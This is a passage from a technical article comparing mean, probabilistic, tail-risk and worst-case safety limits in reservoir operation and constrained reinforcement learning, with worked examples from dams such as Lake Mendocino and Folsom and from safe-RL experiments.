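# Expected, probabilistic and worst-case safety constraints in reservoir operation and reinforcement learning

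## Reservoirs and learned policies as control problems with limits

A policy is a rule that maps the current situation to an action. When chance affects what happens next, the same policy can turn out well on one occasion and badly on another, so whoever sets a safety limit has to decide what the limit applies to. It can apply to the average outcome, the probability of a bad one, the severity of the worst ones, or every outcome considered possible. Reservoir engineers have argued over this choice since the 1960s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, now face the same choice when they train a robot or other controller that must not do damage.

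### The operator's problem

A reservoir evens out a river by storing water when the inflow is high and giving it back when the inflow is low. Once every period (a day, say, or a month) the operator sets the release, the amount of water to let out of the dam. The storage then changes by simple bookkeeping, which hydrologists call the mass balance:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + Q_t - R_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the storage at the start of period $t$, $Q_t$ is the inflow during the period, net of evaporation and leakage, and $R_t$ is the release. Storage also has a minimum and a maximum. Koutsoyiannis, in *Reliability Concepts in Reservoir Design*, includes both limits in the equation, so a reservoir that runs empty delivers less than the demand, and a full one sends the excess over the spillway, the dam's overflow channel.

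The operator has to choose $R_t$ before knowing $Q_t$, and water stored for a drought takes up space that may be needed for a flood. For example, an operator might have to choose between releasing 10 and 40 units from a reservoir that holds 80 and has a capacity of 100. If 60 units flow in, the smaller release leads to a spill of 30, while the larger one leaves the reservoir exactly full. If only 5 flow in, the smaller release leaves 75 units for the dry season, while the larger one leaves 45.

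Lake Mendocino in northern California is an example of this conflict. The *Preliminary Viability Assessment of Lake Mendocino* (2017), from the steering committee for forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), describes how the dam's original manual divided 122,400 acre-feet of storage between the two purposes. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres. The manual reserved up to 54,000 acre-feet as empty space for floods in winter and 11,400 in summer. A storm in December 2012 pushed about 25,000 acre-feet into the flood space. The US Army Corps of Engineers followed the manual and released that water, although no other storm was forecast. The release cut lake levels by more than 35%, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. 2013 then became the driest year on record, and the lake stayed low through 2014. In hindsight the release wasted water, but it would have looked prudent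 if a second big storm had arrived in January.

The committee's simulations give a rough estimate of how much water storage is lost by not knowing the inflow. Over the years 1985 to 2010, the existing rules left a median of 56,220 acre-feet in the lake at the end of the water year. More flexible rules, with forecasts of the quality then available, left 76,277, and perfect foresight would have left 84,000. Ordinary forecasts and some freedom to act on them therefore achieved most of the possible gain, while the remaining uncertainty reduced storage by a little under 8,000 acre-feet. In October 2025 Lake Mendocino became the first reservoir with forecast-informed releases in its Army Corps manual, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* by CW3E, a weather research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, reports a 20% gain in stored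 water in the first year.

### Reinforcement learning and the constrained model

Engineers can let a program search for an operating rule instead of writing one by hand. At each step the program observes the *state*, the information it can use to decide, and picks an *action*. The environment, usually a simulator, moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher the better the step went. A complete trial is a *run*, also called an "episode" or "trajectory" in the literature. The program starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, tries it over many runs, and shifts it towards the actions that led to more total reward. It is never shown the correct action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and shifting it means adjusting the network's numerical weights.

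*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) includes such a task, based on the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy. The state consists of the lake's water level, a running average of past demand, and the time of year. The action is the day's release. A run lasts one year, and daily records from 1946 to 2010 provide 52 years for training and 13 for testing. The reward is a sum of penalties. The policy loses points in proportion to unmet demand, one point for each day the lake is above an overflow threshold, and one for each day it is below a low-water threshold. It is also penalized for releasing more than the demand and for choosing physically impossible releases. Users of the simulator set the weight of each penalty.

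In the simulator, the smallest and largest feasible releases are equal when the lake is above 1.25 metres. The lake then drains as fast as its outlet allows and the policy has no choice left, so it can only limit a flood by planning ahead and acting before the water reaches that level. A policy that Salaorni and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, outperformed four simple rules on the test years and was much better at avoiding overflows.

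Overflow sits inside the reward here, though, and that has a consequence. The weights fix an exchange rate between floods and deliveries, so that enough satisfied demand can pay for a day of flooding. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model in this field, takes the unsafe events out of the reward and gives them a separate number, the *cost*. In the definition that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, a CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$, a distribution of starting states, a run length $H$, and a constraint. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before.) The usual constraint consists of a cost function $c$, which is never negative,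 and a limit $d$. Leaving out the discount factors that some versions apply to later steps, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. Many algorithms enforce the limit by charging a price for each unit of cost and raising the price while the average is too high.

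Each part of the model has a counterpart at the dam:

| CMDP | Reservoir |
|---|---|
| State | Storage, season, perhaps a forecast |
| Action | Release for the coming period |
| Transition to the next state | Mass balance, with a random inflow |
| Reward | Demand met, electricity generated |
| Cost | Days above flood level, or money lost to floods |
| Run | One year, or a longer stretch of years |
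| Policy | Operating rule |

The correspondence is close enough that *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same methods to a power grid and a hydropower reservoir with uncertain seasonal inflows. But the correspondence is inexact in two ways.

An engineer can write down a reservoir's mass balance, which leaves only the inflow uncertain, but a robot's designers often don't know how its surroundings will respond to an action. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the response as an unknown function. They also require every policy tried during learning, not just the final one, to keep its expected cost within the limit.

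The other difference is that releasing water does not change the weather. Salaorni and colleagues class the dam as only "partially controllable" for this reason, but this limit also makes new operating rules easier to test. Because the rain would have fallen anyway, engineers can test a rule that nobody has ever used on sixty years of recorded inflows, and the record stays valid. A learned policy that operates among people changes the situations it will face next, and old logs don't show how those people would have reacted to a different policy.

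### Four forms of a limit

Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. It is a random number, because the inflow is random (or the terrain, or whatever the policy has to cope with). The CMDP limits its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

This is an *expected-cost constraint*. If the cost counts flood days and $d$ is two days a year, a policy can comply with two flood days every year, or with twenty in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. Dam engineers also use such averages. The FIRO Steering Committee compared flood risk under different operating rules by expected annual damage, which for the Russian River basin was $10.4 million under the existing rules and $10.5 million under a simple forecast-based alternative. Expected annual damage could stay the same under a rule that replaced many small floods with one very large one.

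A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost may be too high:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$$

The permitted probability $\delta$ is the risk level, and $1-\delta$ is the reliability. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this form under its finance name, a value-at-risk constraint. When the cost counts violations and $d$ is zero, the formula limits the probability of any violation during the run and is called a *joint* chance constraint.

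The next form looks at how bad the bad runs are. Sort all runs by cost, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$, and average over those. The result is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, and the limit is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le d$$

The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses $\alpha = 0.1$ for the worst 10% of runs, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.9$ for the same 10%.

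Finally, a *worst-case* or *robust* constraint has to hold for everything on a list:

$$\max_{w \in W} C(\pi, w) \le d$$

The list $W$, called the *uncertainty set*, might contain every inflow sequence on record, all inflows between two bounds, or a range of models of how a robot's surroundings behave. The cost of policy $\pi$ when case $w$ occurs is $C(\pi,w)$. The worst-case constraint assigns no probabilities to these cases. The related *almost-sure* constraint uses a probability model and requires $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$.

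*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes a scale from the mean, which is risk-neutral, to the worst case, which is extremely risk-averse. CVaR spans this scale, equalling the mean when $\alpha$ is 100% and approaching the highest possible cost as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. The chance constraint fits the scale less neatly because it ignores how far a cost exceeds $d$.

An invented example shows how much the choice of constraint matters. Suppose three policies earn the same reward. Under policy A, every run has a cost of 20. Under policy B, 99% of runs have no cost and 1% have a cost of 2,000. Under policy C, 90% have no cost and 10% have a cost of 30. If a run is a year at a dam, A causes a minor problem every year, B causes a disaster about once a century, and C causes a minor flood about once a decade.

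| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, limit 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes | 3, passes |
| Share of runs that cost more than 25, limit 5% | 0%, passes | 1%, passes | 10%, fails |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs, limit 50 | 20, passes | 400, fails | 30, passes |
| Highest possible cost, limit 25 | 20, passes | 2,000, fails | 30, fails |

(The 400 arises because the worst 5% of B's runs consist of the 1% that cost 2,000 and another 4% that cost nothing, so a fifth of them carry the whole amount.)

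All three satisfy the mean limit, which does not distinguish A from B. Severity still matters, since B would fail if its disaster had a cost of 3,000 instead of 2,000, but 99 runs with zero cost can offset one with a very high cost. Some trained policies do meet a mean limit while their worst runs far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming tested standard algorithms on simulated robots that have to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the cost of a run. On the easiest of the three tasks, one algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, had a mean cost of 19, while the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. Across all nine combinations of task and algorithm they measured, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In the other eight combinations, the mean was over the limit too, so a mean limit would have ruled them out if the training had managed to enforce it.

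The chance constraint rejects C, whose worst run has a cost of 30, but accepts B, whose worst run has a cost of 2,000. Raising B's worst cost to two million would change nothing, because the constraint depends only on how often the cost exceeds 25. Reservoir designers partly remedy this serious defect by setting a different probability for each kind of failure. Koutsoyiannis gives typical figures. A city's supply reservoir should meet demand in 99% of years, and an irrigation reservoir in a fairly humid climate in only 70 to 85%. A flood that overtops the dam can destroy it, so designers accept a yearly probability of between one in a thousand and one in a million. In the example, a second limit of this kind ("cost above 1,000 in at most 0.1% of runs") would reject B. The remedy works only if someone has identified each kind of failure beforehand and can estimate probabilities that small.

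The limit on the worst 5% sorts the three policies the way most people probably would, but this depends heavily on setting the limit at 50. At 25, C would fail as well.

Only A meets the worst-case limit. This is a serious drawback, since the limit rules out C, which has by far the lowest mean cost, because one run in ten goes 5 units over. The limit also protects only against cases in the uncertainty set, which analysts have to choose. Suppose they fill it with sixty years of inflow records, and B's disaster requires an inflow that never occurred in those years. (If such an inflow has a 1% chance each year, independent of earlier years, a sixty-year record is slightly more likely than not to miss it.) B's highest cost over the set is then zero, so it passes the strictest of the four limits with a better score than A.

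## Limits on average cost

A limit on the mean is the easiest of the four forms to compute with, because the expected cost of a year is the sum of the expected costs of its months, however strongly the months depend on one another. A program can therefore build the best policy one period at a time. Neither the probability of any violation during the year nor the average over the worst runs can be added up by month in this way. Reservoir engineers relied on this property of the mean long before neural networks were trained to operate dams, and they also found its drawbacks early.

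### Planning backwards from the last period

Their method, *stochastic dynamic programming*, begins at the end. In the last period the operator has no future to save water for, so the program can easily find the best release for every possible storage. Then it steps back one period. For each storage it tries every release, adds the benefit of that release to the average benefit of the storage it would leave behind, and keeps the release with the highest total. By the time it gets back to the first period, it has an operating rule for every period and every storage. In symbols,

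$$V_t(S)=\max_{R}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\big[\,b_t(S,R,Q_t)+V_{t+1}(S+Q_t-R)\,\big]$$

where $b_t$ is the net benefit in period $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ is the best expected benefit from the next period onwards. (The storage in the next period follows from the mass balance.)

A hypothetical reservoir with two periods illustrates the procedure. It can hold one unit of water and starts full. Releasing the unit is worth 62 now or 100 in the next period, the dry season. Between the periods, one unit flows in with probability one half, and otherwise nothing does. The program starts with the dry season, when a full reservoir is worth 100 and an empty one nothing, and then works back to the present. Storing the water guarantees a full reservoir and so a benefit of 100. Releasing it brings 62 now and an even chance of a refill, for an expected benefit of 62 + 50 = 112. The rule is therefore to release now, which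 leaves the reservoir empty at the start of the dry season half the time.

*Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint* (Askew, 1974) showed that operating policies with the highest expected net benefit can carry a significant probability of failure. Askew's method subtracts a fixed penalty from the net benefit whenever the system fails. The engineer solves the dynamic program with some penalty, simulates the resulting policy to estimate how often it fails, and, if it fails too often, raises the penalty and solves again. In the two-period example, a penalty of $p$ reduces the value of releasing to $112 - p/2$, so any penalty above 24 makes the program store the water.

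The penalty need not match the actual harm a failure causes. The engineer adjusts it until the failure rate is acceptable. This avoids having to put a dollar value on a city without water, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Askew (1974), in *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, then moved the whole search inside the dynamic program and applied the method to four systems. This change also made the estimate of the failure rate precise. Only limits that the program cannot handle directly need a penalty, because it can treat the others as ordinary restrictions on the release.

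A year later, Askew (1975), in *Use of risk premiums in chance‐constrained dynamic programing*, varied the discount rate instead of the penalty. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it is delayed. He found this feasible and compared it to the premium that investors demand for riskier ventures. But it is less targeted than a penalty, which applies only to failures, because it changes the weight of every future benefit. In the two-period example, a higher rate would even make things worse, because it lowers the value of dry-season water relative to water now.

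### The penalty as a price

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same device under the name of the *Lagrangian method*. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, which has to stay at or below $d$. The method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of cost. If the cost counts failures, $\lambda$ is Askew's penalty. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best.

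A short argument shows why the right price solves the original problem. Suppose that $\pi^*$ has the highest score at some price $\lambda$ and that its expected cost comes out at exactly $d$. Let $\pi$ be any other policy that respects the limit. Since $\pi$ does not score higher than $\pi^*$,

$$J_R(\pi)\;\le\; J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\;\le\; J_R(\pi^*)$$

so no policy within the limit earns more.

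To find the price, the usual algorithms repeat a simple update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps and recent runs supply an estimate of $J_C$. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, also put a ceiling on the price and leave it alone when no run has finished since the last update. The main difference from Askew's loop is one of pace. He solved for the best policy at every penalty, whereas a learning program adjusts its policy a little, then the price a little, and never has the exact best policy for any price.

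The update depends only on the gap between the average cost and the limit. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same average cost therefore get the same correction, even if their costs are distributed differently across runs.

Adjusting the penalty in steps also tends to overshoot. In the two-period reservoir example with a 10% limit on the dry-season failure rate, the engineer raises the penalty by 1 for every percentage point above the limit and lowers it by 1 for every point below. At a penalty of zero, the program releases the water and fails 50% of the time, so the penalty rises to 40. The program then stores the water and never fails, so the penalty falls to 30 and then 20. Since 20 is below the threshold of 24 for storing water, the program releases again and the penalty rises to 60. The search then repeats a five-round cycle, with a failure rate of zero in four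 rounds and 50% in the other. The failure rate averages 10% over the cycle, but none of the policies in it has a failure rate near 10%.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves a bound on the violation averaged over all the policies that occur during training. Several policies below the limit can therefore offset one far above it. The bound is useful because it shows that the search does not drift further and further above the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy the engineers finally install meets the limit.

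Neural-network policies also alternate between meeting and breaking the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, explain that the penalty weight falls once the policy complies, so the pursuit of reward leads it to break the limit again. They suspect that the program's estimates of future reward also contribute, because it learns them mostly from unsafe behaviour and they may be unreliable once the policy behaves safely. They add a second penalty weight, which rises whenever the program finds a nearby action with a lower estimated cost violation and stays constant once the policy complies. On a simulated robot that has to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25, this cut the mean cost from 24.1 to 9.6 and left the reward almost unchanged (23.3 instead of 23.5).

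Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is a different attempt to avoid the see-saw. It allows only small changes to the policy and uses an estimate of the cost that holds near the current policy to keep each change within the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object in *PROSH* that this estimate becomes less reliable as the steps get larger, and that individual steps have no formal guarantee, even late in training. They also write that the Lagrangian method finds good compromises between reward and cost with enough iterations and tuning, but cannot guarantee safety at any particular time.

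### Policies that toss a coin

The failure rate of the two-period reservoir never settled at 10% because no fixed rule has that rate. Always storing gives 0% and always releasing gives 50%. A randomised rule can meet the limit exactly. If the operator releases with probability 0.2 and stores otherwise, the reservoir is empty in 10% of dry seasons and the expected benefit is 102.4, compared with 100 for always storing, the only fixed rule that complies. Rossman introduced randomised release rules to reservoir management in 1977.

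Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a minimal example from reinforcement learning. The policy chooses between two actions, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy picks each action half the time, which gives an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5 each. If the safe action has zero cost and zero reward, the risky one must have an expected cost and an expected reward of 1 each. A method that blocks unsafe actions outright, as classic shields do, would rule out the risky action and lose all of the reward.

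This is typical of limits on the mean. With finitely many states, actions and periods and a single such limit, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies can always achieve the best result, but one deterministic policy may not. The penalty method can also miss the best fixed rule. Suppose the operator of the two-period reservoir had a third option, such as a rule based on a weak forecast, with a benefit of 101 and a failure rate of 10%. This would be the best fixed rule within the limit, but no penalty makes it the highest-scoring option, because releasing scores higher when the penalty is below 24 and storing scores higher when it is above 24. Singh and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of weighted sums, which can find only those policies that no mixture of other policies beats.

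What does the coin mean for a single run? Before the toss, the reservoir has a 10% chance of failing. After the toss it has either no chance of failing or a 50% chance, and the operator knows which. So in one year out of five, the people at the dam knowingly follow a rule with five times the permitted risk, and their defence is that they would probably have done something else. A fixed rota, with releases every fifth year, has the same average and the same problem. (A manager of the Lake Como dam had a more basic objection to averages, which belongs with the worst-case rules for reservoirs.)

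The randomised rule makes more sense when one owner runs a hundred small reservoirs and bears all the losses, since the average is then close to the owner's actual result in any given year. For a single dam above a single city, an extra 2.4 in expected benefit seems a poor reason to randomise. Allowing intermediate releases would usually reduce that advantage, because a rule that releases half a unit may come closer to the limit than either extreme.

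Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy that picks its actions partly at random, and engineers often switch the randomness off after training. Tetteh and Fleming, for instance, tested all their policies with it off. If a policy met the limit only because it mixed two behaviours, removing the randomness changes its mean cost, so the test has to use the version that will run.

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

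If training succeeds and the expected cost is at or below $d$, at most one run in $k$ can cost $k \times d$ or more, because the cost of a run is never negative. A limit of 25 on the mean therefore guarantees only that at most a tenth of the runs cost 250 or more, and that the worst tenth average at most 250. If the worst tenth averaged more, they alone would push the mean above 25.

Some real policies come close to such ceilings. Tetteh and Fleming trained a simulated robot to push a box past hazards, with a limit of 25 on average cost. Under a Lagrangian algorithm, the mean cost was 8, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 76. Under a second algorithm, the mean was 20 and the worst tenth averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so practically all of the second algorithm's cost came from one run in ten. Both algorithms earned a reward of about zero, so neither gained anything from these costs.

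A measured average below the limit doesn't show that the expected cost is also below it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the goal-seeking robot had a mean cost of 24.1 under a standard Lagrangian algorithm, just inside the limit of 25. But the standard deviation over 500 test runs was 22.0, which gives a standard error of about 1, so the true mean could easily be 25.5. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the 500 runs came from only five separately trained policies.

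The sampling-based method of Vignola and colleagues offers a stronger assurance, keeping the expected cost within the limit with high probability throughout learning. It starts from a rough model of how the system responds to actions. It then draws many random variants of that model and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tighter limit in all of them. If at least one variant is close enough to the real system, the policy also meets the original limit in that system.

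How many variants this takes depends on how often a random one comes close. If the probability is $q$, and the program should have a close one with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For example, if one variant in a hundred comes close, 299 variants are enough for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues admit that the number their theory requires can be very large, but report that far fewer sufficed in practice, including on a real robot. The assurance also requires engineers to know a bound on how wrong the rough model can be, and to have at least one policy that stays within the limit, with some margin, for every model inside that bound. Vignola and colleagues argue that some knowledge of this kind is necessary because without it nobody can certify any policy as safe.

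The "high probability" here is the probability that the mean cost is within the limit, and it reflects how much information the program has about the system. With complete information it would be 100%, but a tenth of the runs could still have a cost of nearly 250. Neither an accurate measurement of the mean nor a high-confidence bound on it guarantees that each run stays within the limit.

A smaller problem is that Askew's penalty applies to every failure, so it controls the expected *number* of failures, whereas he wanted to limit the *probability* of failure. In the two-period example these are the same, because the reservoir can fail only once. Over fifty years they can differ a lot, because the failures may be concentrated in a few of the possible futures. The difference matters when the limit applies to the reservoir's whole life. *Reliability‐constrained reservoir control problems*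 (Sniedovich, 1979) develops a dynamic programming method for limits of that kind.

### The runs behind the average

Singh and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates what average cost does not capture. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a program collects resources and earns points for achievements. In one task, killing a harmless animal counts as a violation. Animals are easy food, and a program without any limit killed at least one in 95% of its runs. It could eat plants instead, but would score fewer points.

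The experiment compared several ways of training the program. One put a fixed weight on violations. Another was the Lagrangian method with a limit of 0.5 violations per run on average. A third counted violations in each run separately and gave almost no credit for points in any run with more than one. The table shows policies with similar average rewards, each tested over about 2,400 runs.

| Training objective | Mean reward | Runs with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst 10% of runs |
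|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on violations | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, mean limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Each run judged separately | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

On a plot of average reward against average violations, all the methods lie along the same curve, so averages alone give no reason to prefer one to another. The Lagrangian program kept to its limit, averaging 0.5 killings per run, because about half of its runs (48%) contained a killing and hardly any contained two.

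In this task the mean limit did rather well, and judging each run separately had only a small advantage. The advantage was much larger in a second task, where a violation meant cutting more wood than a quota allowed. The Lagrangian program had more than one violation in 55% of its runs, compared with 10% for the program that judged each run separately. In their worst tenth of runs, the two programs averaged 3.73 and 1.14 violations respectively. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers matched the programs by reward, so the Lagrangian one may have had a looser limit, and because one of the training runs collapsed.

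Singh and colleagues recommend the simpler mean limit when the constrained quantity is something like electricity or bandwidth, because a run that uses too little offsets one that uses too much. A mean limit becomes a problem when a good run cannot make up for a bad one, such as a run that kills an animal or floods a town. Whether runs can offset each other therefore seems to be the right test for using a mean limit, and the answer depends on the harm rather than the algorithm.

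Even for a single run, the total cost does not show whether the unsafe steps were scattered or consecutive. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give the example of ten unsafe steps scattered along the edge of a forbidden zone, which have the same total cost as ten in a row through the middle of it. They propose recording the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the run. In one of their test tasks, with a limit of 5, the Lagrangian algorithm SAC-Lag had a final mean cost of 3.3 and another, TRPO-Lag, had 9.4, so only SAC-Lag met the limit on average cost. But in the middle third of training, in the worst tenth of cases, SAC-Lag's longest unsafe stretch took up 63% of the run, compared with 22% for TRPO-Lag. That difference would matter for a robot that can overheat, or a crop that can survive one dry week but not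 five.

The simplest response is to tighten the mean limit. Liu and colleagues lowered the limit for the goal-seeking robot from 25 to 5. Under the standard Lagrangian algorithm, the mean cost fell from 24.1 to 4.1 and the standard deviation from 22.0 to 7.6, while the reward fell only from 23.5 to 22.7. For any set of runs, the worst tenth averages at most the mean plus three standard deviations, or about 27 here. A mean limit of 5 was therefore nearly enough to guarantee that the worst tenth would average below 25.

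Tetteh and Fleming report nearly the opposite result on the same kind of task. They tried four families of stricter constraints, and as they tightened each one, the reward fell towards zero while the cost in the worst tenth stayed above roughly 130. It is not clear why the two results differ, but Liu and colleagues trained for three million steps instead of one million and used a different base algorithm, and either could matter. On tasks where a simulated robot has to move without going too fast, Tetteh and Fleming did find that lower mean limits brought the worst tenth under control, though they used a single training run per setting. Tightening the limit is easy to try, but the worst runs need to be checked afterwards, because nothing in the method makes them improve along with the mean.

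### Learned reservoir operators

Stochastic dynamic programming needs a table with an entry for every situation, and the table grows fast as quantities are added. A reservoir with 100 storage levels and 12 months needs 1,200 entries. Three connected reservoirs need 12 million, and adding mountain snow depth at 20 levels makes it 240 million. Each new quantity also needs its own probability model. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, give these as the reasons for turning to reinforcement learning, which can work without the table or explicit probabilities. Castelletti and colleagues applied it to the daily operation of an Italian reservoir as early as 2001, and in 2007 Lee and Labadie found that it did better than two versions of stochastic dynamic programming on a pair of reservoirs in South Korea.

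Learned operators usually have no separate limit on floods or shortages. Both go into the reward as penalties, as in the Lake Como task. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi trained four algorithms to run Folsom Reservoir, which supplies water to the area around Sacramento in California and protects the city from floods. The reward for a month is

$$r_t = G_t - D_t^2 + P_t$$

where $G_t$ is the electricity generated in gigawatt-hours, $D_t$ is the shortage in thousands of acre-feet, and $P_t$ is zero or negative. The researchers chose $P_t$ so that a spill beyond the capacity of the river downstream weighs far more than a shortage.

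Squaring the shortage is sensible because it makes one shortage of 10,000 acre-feet count as much as a hundred shortages of 1,000, so the average responds to severity. A limit on the mean could do the same by using a cost that grows faster than the damage it measures. But the choice of units also makes a shortage of 10,000 acre-feet cancel exactly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, a trade-off that may be unintended. And each month's shortage is squared separately, so three bad months in a row count the same as three bad months in different decades.

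Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi test the policies with four measures of shortage: the share of demand that the reservoir meets, how often a month of shortage is followed by a month without one, the size of the average shortage, and how bad the worst year gets. They conclude that two of the types of algorithm they tried meet the reservoir's demands robustly. None of the measures covers floods, which enter the reward through a penalty that the researchers set by judgement.

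*Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and colleagues, 2020) studies the Bansagar Dam in India, where critics blamed severe downstream floods in 2016 and 2018 on filling the reservoir early in the monsoon. The reward combines potential rice and wheat harvests, hydropower, and flood damage. Flood damage rises with the 170th power of the highest water level over two weeks, so near the top of the dam each extra metre adds about 64% to the damage. The simulator assigns a damage of 80 to the collapse of the dam.

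The researchers trained three algorithms, two of which clearly beat a fixed release schedule when tested on the rainfall of 2019. One test year is enough to compare harvests and electricity, but it provides almost no evidence about floods that come once in a generation. A policy trained directly on the rainfall record of 2012 to 2018 did poorly in the test, possibly because it had learned the peculiarities of those seven years.

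Both projects penalize floods, as Askew penalized failures, but unlike him they do not compare the resulting flood frequency with a stated limit and adjust the penalty until the limit is met. This step would not be hard to add. At Folsom, the largest safe release downstream is 130,000 cubic feet per second (about 3,700 cubic metres per second), so the simulation could count the years in which the flow exceeds it. Training took about 25 hours on a 16-core machine, so ten rounds of adjustment would take about ten days. The Lagrangian update would instead adjust the penalty within a single round of training.

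## Chance constraints in reservoir planning and operation

Askew had to find the right penalty by trial and error. Planners can avoid this by writing the permitted probability of failure into the problem. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed a method of this kind that searches for the best decision rule of a form chosen in advance. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) then showed that some of these problems have a "deterministic equivalent", an ordinary optimisation problem with no random quantities.

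Suppose a dam should have room for next month's inflow with a probability of 90%, and the inflow is at most 50 units in 90% of such months. The constraint then requires at least 50 units of free space. This amount is the 90% *quantile* of the inflow, which engineers estimate from the river's records.

This works one month ahead, but storage two years from now depends on all the inflows and releases in between. Its quantiles therefore depend on the operating rule, which the planner is still looking for.

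### The linear decision rule

Revelle, Joeres and Kirby (1969), in *The linear decision rule in reservoir management and design*, got around this problem by restricting the form of the rule. In each period, the operator releases

$$R_t = S_t - b_t$$

where $b_t$ is a number that the planner fixes in advance, usually one for each season. Inserting the rule into the mass balance gives

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + Q_t - (S_t - b_t) = Q_t + b_t$$

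The starting storage cancels. At the end of any period, the reservoir holds that period's inflow plus a constant, whatever happened in earlier years. The next release is just as simple:

$$R_{t+1} = S_{t+1} - b_{t+1} = Q_t + b_t - b_{t+1}$$

Each storage and each release now contains only one random number, an inflow, and the rule has no influence on its distribution. Let $q_t(p)$ be the $p$ quantile of $Q_t$ and $K$ the capacity of the reservoir. The requirement that storage stay within the capacity with reliability $1-\delta$ then turns into an ordinary inequality:

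$$\mathbb{P}(S_{t+1}\le K)\ge 1-\delta \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(Q_t\le K-b_t)\ge 1-\delta \;\Longleftrightarrow\; K-b_t\ge q_t(1-\delta)$$

The same steps work for a minimum storage and a minimum release, where the danger is a low inflow:

$$b_t+q_t(\delta)\ge S_{\min}, \qquad b_t-b_{t+1}+q_t(\delta)\ge R_{\min}$$

The quantiles are known numbers, so all three inequalities are linear in $K$ and the $b_t$. Finding the smallest reservoir that satisfies them is a linear program, a type of problem computers could already solve quickly in 1969.

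Suppose a river has a wet season, with 10% and 90% inflow quantiles of 60 and 140 units, and a dry season, with quantiles of 10 and 50. The planner wants at least 40 units in storage at the end of each season and a release of at least 30 in each, each with 90% reliability. The release in a season is the storage at its start minus a constant, $b_{\text{wet}}$ or $b_{\text{dry}}$, so the storage at its end is the inflow plus that constant. To end the dry season with 40 units after an inflow of 10, $b_{\text{dry}}$ must be at least 30. The dry-season release is the wet-season inflow plus $b_{\text{wet}}$ minus $b_{\text{dry}}$, so with an inflow of 60 it reaches 30 only if $b_{\text{wet}}$ is at least zero. The reservoir must also hold a wet-season inflow of 140 plus $b_{\text{wet}}$, so the smallest capacity is 140. The operator then releases everything in storage at the start of the wet season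 and everything except 30 units at the start of the dry season.

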